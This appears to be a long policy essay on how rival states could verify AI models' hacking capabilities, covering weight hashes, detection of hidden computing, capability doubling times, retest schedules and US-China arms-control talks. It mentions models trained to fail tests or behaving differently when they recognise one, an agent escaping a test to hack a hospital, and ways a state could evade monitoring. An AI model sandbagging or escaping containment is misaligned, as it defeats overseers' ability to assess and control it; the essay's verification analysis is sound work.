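When the hashes don't match, B knows that the file has changed but not how. Altering one of GLM-5's 744 billion weights gives a completely different hash, and so does retraining the whole model. B couldn't tell from the new hash whether A had reordered the units inside the expert blocks, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, or fine-tuned the model on thousands of successful intrusions.

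AISI concluded from the gap between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. B should therefore treat a model with a new hash as untested, without assuming that it is stronger.

A matching hash can also mislead B if it covers only the main weights file. A could leave that file unchanged and load an adapter, a much smaller file of extra weights, alongside it. Developers often fine-tune models this way because it takes little compute, so the hash has to cover adapters as well.

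Even when a company cooperates with testers, the model it releases may differ from the one they tested. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, around the time AISI finished testing the pre-release version. Without hashes of both versions, outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the weights were the same.

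### Why a perfect test cannot rule out a stronger model

Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has a stronger model it hasn't declared. A's declared model then fails every task in a well-run test. It would have failed whether or not the other model existed, so B's estimate should still be 30 per cent. More attempts, better tasks and deeper access to the declared model wouldn't change that estimate.

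OpenAI was in a comparable position in August 2026, when it announced that its next model might reach the Critical level for hacking on its own risk scale. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

Testing only Sol that month would have given an accurate result for Sol but a badly misleading picture of what OpenAI had. The two models differed on Zero Energy, and Irregular also found that the success rate on its hard challenges was 17 per cent for Sol and 39 per cent for Astra, while on its easy ones it was 14 per cent for Sol and 63 per cent for Astra. OpenAI chose to disclose that a stronger model was coming, but a state trying to reassure a rival would have good reason to keep such a model secret.

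### Looking for hidden computing

B can't search every drive in A's territory for a weights file. Baker and his co-authors propose looking for the computing instead, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, and chips are much harder to hide than data. A could try to hide that work either by running an undeclared job in a data centre that B knows about or by building a data centre that B doesn't know about.

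B has to watch for both hidden jobs in known data centres and hidden data centres, since A will use whichever B is less likely to catch. If B would catch 95 per cent of the hidden jobs but only 30 per cent of the hidden data centres, its chance of catching A is about 30 per cent.

The working paper sets out six layers of verification. Each is meant to cover both hiding places without help from the others.

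| Layer | Hidden work in a known data centre | A hidden data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of all their work | Chips slow down unless they receive regular approval | The chips must resist both their owner and their maker |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips doesn't fit the declared work | Inspectors track samples of chips from factory to destruction | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
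| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Chips draw more power than the declared work needs | Tamper-proof servers refuse undeclared work | Small amounts of computing fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report it | Staff or builders report it | A may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other | Staff contradict each other | People may lie well |
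| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal it | The same | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Chip tracking and server sealing could each be combined with either the taps or the sensors. Tracking would be hardest for the chips A already owns, because nobody kept the necessary records when A bought them.

The approval system in the first row would soon make the chips in a hidden data centre useless. But it would also let B disable A's chips, so A would probably refuse it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of A's chips could issue the approvals while B monitored those chips' communications. B would then learn about any chips that requested approval but couldn't disable them. The larger problem is that existing chips are unlikely to be secure enough. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

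The last three layers depend on how many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, B would have about a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it. If A used only 20 people, that chance would fall to 18 per cent, and A would choose those 20 for their loyalty. Baker and his co-authors also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers needed, which would weaken these layers further.

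Evading one layer can expose A to another. To defeat the chips' security features, A might have to alter a chip design, and an interviewee with chip manufacturing experience said many people at the factory would normally know about such a change. Any of them could tell B. Satellite images can't reveal an underwater data centre, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff might talk. This protection would be weaker if one small, disciplined team could keep quiet, pass its interviews and avoid B's spies, because all three personnel layers would then fail together.

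Baker and his co-authors judge that the personnel layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. They expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. When they surveyed the field in early 2025, most of the open problems they identified were receiving little or no work. But they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and they conclude that states could eventually have all six layers.

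Even then, B would not have a full completeness claim. The proposal covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, but A could fine-tune an existing model for hacking with a few dozen chips and then run single attacks on even fewer. A might also have trained a strong model before the monitoring began and stored the weights. GLM-5's weights, at 1.5 terabytes, fit on one ordinary drive. The six layers could give B good evidence that A isn't training a large new model in secret or running one on a massive scale, but they couldn't rule out a stored model.

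### How quickly a result goes out of date

AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long the task would take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, six months is 1.28 doublings, so a six-month-old result would understate the length of task the best models can complete by a factor of about 2.4. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks on the day of the test, the best model six months later could handle tasks of almost two and a half hours.

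Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on general software tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
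|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| AISI, from METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |

AISI's February figure is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The six-month factor is then between 2.3 and 2.8.

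The larger uncertainty is whether the trend has since become steeper. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded it, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because they succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. The 2.5-million-token cap also affects the comparison, because newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones do. The gap between an old result and the current best is therefore probably wider for an attacker who can spend freely.

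Later results also point to faster progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it, and came out only five months after the first public model to finish the easier 32-step range, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's December assessment that there is "currently no evidence" of a coming slowdown.

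These growth rates describe the strongest models, and A's tested model doesn't improve by itself. But if A is behind, it can catch up by downloading a newer open-weight model. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects the ability shown on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027. An assurance that A can't break into such a network could therefore become false within about a year, even if A trained no models itself.

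A lower bound can become outdated for a different reason. The model that passed is still available to A, but its targets may have become harder to attack. Help Net Security notes that the computers on Zero Energy had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a success against them is weaker evidence about a network that B has patched since. A state that relies on a demonstration to deter its rival may also have to repeat it.

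### When the score stays the same

A's model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. A can improve the scaffold, as Wei and colleagues did, or run more copies. Going from 100 chips to 1,000 would raise the earlier estimate of 1,080 attempts a day to 10,800, but a hash of the weights would not change.

Success rates can also miss progress between models. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, so B would see no difference if it asked only for the success rate. But the median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released a little over two months later, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. At those prices, $1 million pays for about 2,300 successful attacks on the range with the older model and about 6,000 with the newer one. The two states could include cost in the test, for example by asking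 whether the model can finish with less than an agreed amount of computing.

### Registration, retests and an expiry date

To keep its information current, B would need a standing arrangement with A. Before using each new model, A would register it by publishing a hash of its weights, scaffold and any adapters. The entry would also state which registered model the new one came from and how much computing A had added. Testing every checkpoint would be impractical because training produces so many. The working paper suggests testing at regular intervals of training computing or benchmark performance. For example, the states might agree on a test after every 10 per cent increase in training computing, and another before A uses a model outside its training site.

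B should also retest if an unregistered hash appears on a monitored machine, or if a new scaffold makes other models much better at hacking. B could try that scaffold on the weights A has already registered. If A gained many more chips, it could make more attacks, so B would have to recalculate its risk even if it didn't repeat the test. If an open-weight model passed a test that A's model had failed, the old result would no longer reassure B, because A could download that model the same day.

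Some retests should follow a calendar in case B misses the other triggers. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and B wants the best models to advance by no more than half between tests, it should test about every 2.7 months. B should choose some of the dates at short notice, because A could otherwise finish a new model just after each scheduled test and use it untested until the next one.

The supply of good tests may be the tightest constraint. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, longer than one doubling time, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. B would have to start building the next range before using the current one, and would probably need several under construction at once.

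Every result should have an expiry date, which depends on the safety margin. B already needs a margin of about sevenfold to allow for larger token budgets. If the result must also cover whatever A might train in the next six months, B has to multiply that margin by 2.4, to about 17. The 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours, so A's model would have to be unable to do tasks that take a person longer than about 70 minutes. Few states with a serious AI programme could meet that limit. An earlier expiry date would allow a smaller margin but require more frequent tests.

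The NCSC's advice in effect treated risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The newest of these were then 11 months old, and the best models would have improved about fivefold in that time, according to AISI's February estimate.

If a result expires before A agrees to a retest, B should go back to treating A's ability as unknown. A late test doesn't prove that A cheated. Baker and his co-authors recommend responding to ambiguous signs in stages. B would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, then demand more intrusive checks, and only then call on A to pause the computers concerned. A's models would stay registered throughout, so a later test could still show whether A had been honest.

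## Would rival states agree to be tested?

A register of models with regular retests would work only if A kept agreeing to it, and even a single test reveals something to B that A might prefer to hide. A's government has to weigh the benefit of being believed against what B learns. Defence scholars have studied the same choice for submarines, aircraft and electronic weapons, which can also become less useful once a rival knows about them.

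### When do states reveal a secret weapon?

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities," which may stop working once an enemy finds out about them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans took years to recover some of their tracking ability. But a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so the tracking couldn't deter the Soviets while it stayed secret.

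States hide some of these capabilities and reveal others. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival might struggle to counter it. Their earlier article gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it used, so the United States kept it secret. But when Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released radio messages that American intelligence had intercepted. Many other systems could intercept such messages, and the Soviets would have needed a lot of time and money to change their procedures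 and encryption.

A single exploit that B could patch in a day resembles CANOPY WING. A model that keeps finding flaws is more like the radio intercepts, since B can't harden all its networks at once. Green and Long's rule therefore suggests that A could reveal the model's strength without losing too much, as long as it hides the exploits. The case for revealing it is weaker if B has a capable model of its own, because B can then find and patch flaws much faster.

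A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect but apparently fed them false information about the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) similarly recommends that a state reveal what it can do and withhold the technical data. A sealed test that releases only a yes or no would let A do this without lying about the model's methods. If B discovered such a lie, it would doubt the test too.

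Hacking is harder to demonstrate than stealth. Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation argued in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013) that a cyber capability exists only in relation to a particular target, and that getting into a system is not the same as making it fail in a useful way. B's leaders could therefore accept that A's model had completed the 32-step range and still doubt that it could shut down their power grid. To remove that doubt, A might have to leave a mark inside the real grid. B could treat that as an attack, and its engineers would then look for how A got in.

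The impression a display makes can also differ from what it proves. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns in full view, while American ships kept theirs inside the hull and looked weaker despite having far superior technology. A perfect score on a cyber range might likewise impress a president more than it impresses the president's technical advisers. A's allies may also be watching, and they may be more willing to stand by a state that looks likely to win.

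### When does showing strength provoke a rival?

A lower bound on A's strength deters best when B is considering an attack that it would call off if it knew A's real strength. B also has to believe that A will hold back if left alone. Otherwise, B gains nothing by backing down.

If B has time to respond, it may build up its own forces instead. A state may even want its rival to do this. An article in War on the Rocks explains that revealing a weapon can provoke a useful reaction, as when American investment in bombers exploited the Soviet military's attachment to air defence. A report by the Washington think tank CSBA likewise suggests revealing secret capabilities to make rivals spend money on defence. With AI, that strategy could easily backfire. B might patch its hospitals and power stations, which would remove some of A's advantage without making B more dangerous. But it might instead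 train a stronger hacking model, and A would then have started a race.

Showing strength can be most dangerous when it convinces B that its position will soon get worse. In Fearon's terms, suppose that the states dispute $100, that war would cost each of them $10, and that B has an even chance of winning today. Fighting now is worth $40 to B. A's demonstration then convinces B that its chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent within a year. War would then be worth $70 to A, so A would refuse any settlement that left B with more than $30. A could promise B $45 today, but in a year A would do better by breaking the promise and fighting. B therefore has a reason to attack while it still can, even though it now knows exactly how strong A is.

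A's timing therefore matters. If its score shows a decisive advantage, B may hold back, but if the score shows that A will soon have one, B may be frightened into acting. In the second case, A would do better to stay vague unless it could give B something that A couldn't later take back.

Staying vague is harder once credible tests are available. Suppose B thinks A's model is equally likely to complete an average of 10, 20 or 30 steps of the range. If A stays silent, B initially assumes 20. But A would gain by taking the test if its model completes 30, so B will take silence to mean 10 or 20, an average of 15. A would then also gain by taking the test if its model completes 20, so it stays silent only if its model completes 10.

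States with strong models may also refuse tests, either to protect their methods or to keep the advantage of surprise, so a rival can't tell from a refusal whether a state's model is weak. But the less a test reveals about a state's methods, the less convincing it is to refuse in order to protect them. Better privacy technology could therefore put pressure on states that would rather not be tested.

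### What would A have to open up?

How much A has to reveal depends on what it wants B to believe.

| A's purpose | What B has to believe | What A must allow | Main danger to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter B | A lower bound for a model that A can use | One well-supervised success | B improves its defences or speeds up its own programme |
| Reassure B about a particular model | An upper bound for that model, and that it is the one in use | Long tests with deep access | B learns how the model works and where A is weak |
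| Keep an agreed limit | The same for every model, and that A has declared them all | Repeated tests and monitoring of A's computers | B also learns where A's computers are and what they do |

An agreed limit is the most demanding of these, because A has to accept monitoring for as long as the limit lasts.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough about a state's weapons for a rival to detect cheating, without revealing so much that the state's security suffers. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

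Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs help by letting B check a claim while seeing less of everything else, but they can't hide the claim itself. If A proves that none of its models can complete the 32-step range, B learns that A can't use a model to answer a cyberattack in kind. That might tempt B to attack. A could lower this risk by insisting that both states take the test and that the machine release both answers together. It could also offer to prove only that its model's abilities are below some high limit, though the safety margins B needs would push the limit down.

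Monitoring computers exposes even more. A seminar summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, points out that information gathered to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. To support a completeness claim, A would have to declare its large data centres. In a war, B could use that list to choose which to bomb.

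AI also has many civilian uses, which makes this trade-off worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are most likely when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when it isn't deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI models meet neither condition. The same chips can serve a bank's customers and later attack a network, so B can't check for the attack without seeing some of the bank's traffic or trusting a machine to do the checking.

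Rivals sometimes accept intrusive checks. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, discussed on the New Books Network (2026), argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. A state's willingness to be tested may therefore depend as much on who governs it and its rival as on how good the test is.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

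The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to let the other test a secret model. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

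Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. President Trump made clear that he did not want to share much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more.

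Through the incident channel, a government would learn that something had gone wrong, but not how strong its rival's models are. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared it to the Cold War line between the Kremlin and the White House, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Analysts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. The two governments would still have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it.

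A report could accidentally reveal some of what a state's models can do. If A told B that an agent had escaped from a test and broken into a hospital in B, B would learn that A had a model capable of at least that. So A would have some reason to delay such a report or leave out details. Paul Triolo, one of the analysts, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

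The plan to exchange testing methods is closer to the problem of proving what a model can do. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). B could learn how A runs a test, but not how A's models scored. Even sharing methods may be difficult. In June, an American executive order set up voluntary government tests of the most capable models' hacking skills, using a classified benchmark. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American attack and defence operations. If the United States were the verifier, it would have as much reason to protect its tests as China would to protect its model.

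The November summit in Shenzhen produced little that B could check. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No test of a model could verify that promise, because it concerns how commanders make decisions.

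The incident channel was not yet working on 16 November, three days before the summit, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. That same day, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious body to run tests with the other. Asia Society argues that no institution has both expertise in model testing and political authority. CAISI can test American models only if their developers agree, and China has no equivalent body with clear authority. Even if Trump and Xi wanted to test each other's models, they would first have to decide who could sign the agreement and who would judge the results.

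### Chinese arguments for verification

Some Chinese experts openly support checks that don't require sharing a model. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI systems can keep records that are hard to falsify, and that cryptography can prove something to an outsider without exposing the weights. Dong calls for rigorous tests of models' dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to write attack code, and favours repeatable tests run by third parties. Liu Chong of CICIR, a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has also said that the two countries need not share their models' parameters.

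Dong explains why American tests alone won't persuade Beijing. A system built around the closed models of American companies looks inseparable from those companies' interests, and labels such as "frontier" can help to shut out competitors. Dong also accepts that an open promise of safety from China would do little to reassure Washington without outside checks. Dong proposes that scientists from both countries and elsewhere decide together what to test and what evidence to require. Testing would have to be continuous, because developers update models quickly and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

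Dong writes mainly about models that companies plan to release. A secret military model is a harder case, since A could deny that it exists. Support for open testing of commercial models therefore doesn't show that either government would submit its most secret model.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct joint attempt so far to work out what the two countries could check. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions of AI safety, published it on 24 November. The writers, who come from China, the United States and Europe, look at how to turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In A's case, oversight would roughly correspond to evaluators and inspectors, proof to cryptography, and infrastructure to secure chips and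 network taps.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of these methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. Their framework deals with commitments that both countries share, so it fits reassurance and agreed limits better than deterrence, in which a state wants to frighten its rival and has made no such commitment.

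### How rivals measured each other's bombs

American and Soviet scientists once tested verification methods together on real weapons. In 1974, their governments agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to enforce the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

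The Americans favoured measuring explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers, which were less intrusive. Scientists tried both methods on the same explosions and compared them. The two governments then agreed on detailed rules for measuring tests, and the 1974 treaty came into force in December 1990.

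*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on verification. A and B could start with something much less sensitive than a bomb. Without exposing a secret model, each could run an open-weight model such as GLM-5 on its own cyber range and then on the other's, with an agreed scaffold and token budget. If the scores differed, they could look for a faulty network or a scoring error before relying on the ranges to test a secret model. They would still have to use ranges that they were willing to give away.

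The precedent is weaker for proving an upper bound on what a model can do. A can train a model to fail when it is tested, whereas measuring a bomb's explosion doesn't change its force. The 1974 treaty also limited the explosions, so scientists could measure what it restricted, while a limit on hacking ability would cover what a model might do later with better software or more computing power. The two countries took 16 years to bring their treaty into force, but the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling in months.

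### The case against expecting an agreement

Sceptics doubt that better methods will persuade rivals to limit themselves. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states won't restrict capabilities they consider vital to their goals. It also accuses Washington of overlooking violations to protect the negotiating process. Officials could easily do the same with AI by blaming a missing record or a mismatched hash on a technical fault.

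Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the less sweeping objection that technical questions about verification matter only if both sides are open to a deal. The Joint Verification Experiment partly supports this view, because relations between Washington and Moscow were already improving when it took place. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said that the United States and China view the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need, and he suggested discussing standards and guidelines instead.

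Supporters of verification, including Harack and colleagues, reply that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend partly on whether states can verify it. Dong makes a similar point about Cold War arms control, which did not require the two sides to trust each other first. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures now, so they are available if both governments later want them.

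History partly supports both sides of this argument. Verification can't make a government want limits, but a government that wants them may still reject them if it can't detect cheating. States can take small steps before the argument is settled. At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" that starts with limited information about incidents, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured non-binding technical exchanges. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if those exchanges seem too risky.

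The sceptics' objections apply mainly to upper bounds and agreed limits, which require A to give something up and B to believe that A has done so. The objections matter much less if A only wants to prove that it is strong. A could then take B's test because it expected to gain from the result, even if relations were terrible and neither state intended to limit its models.
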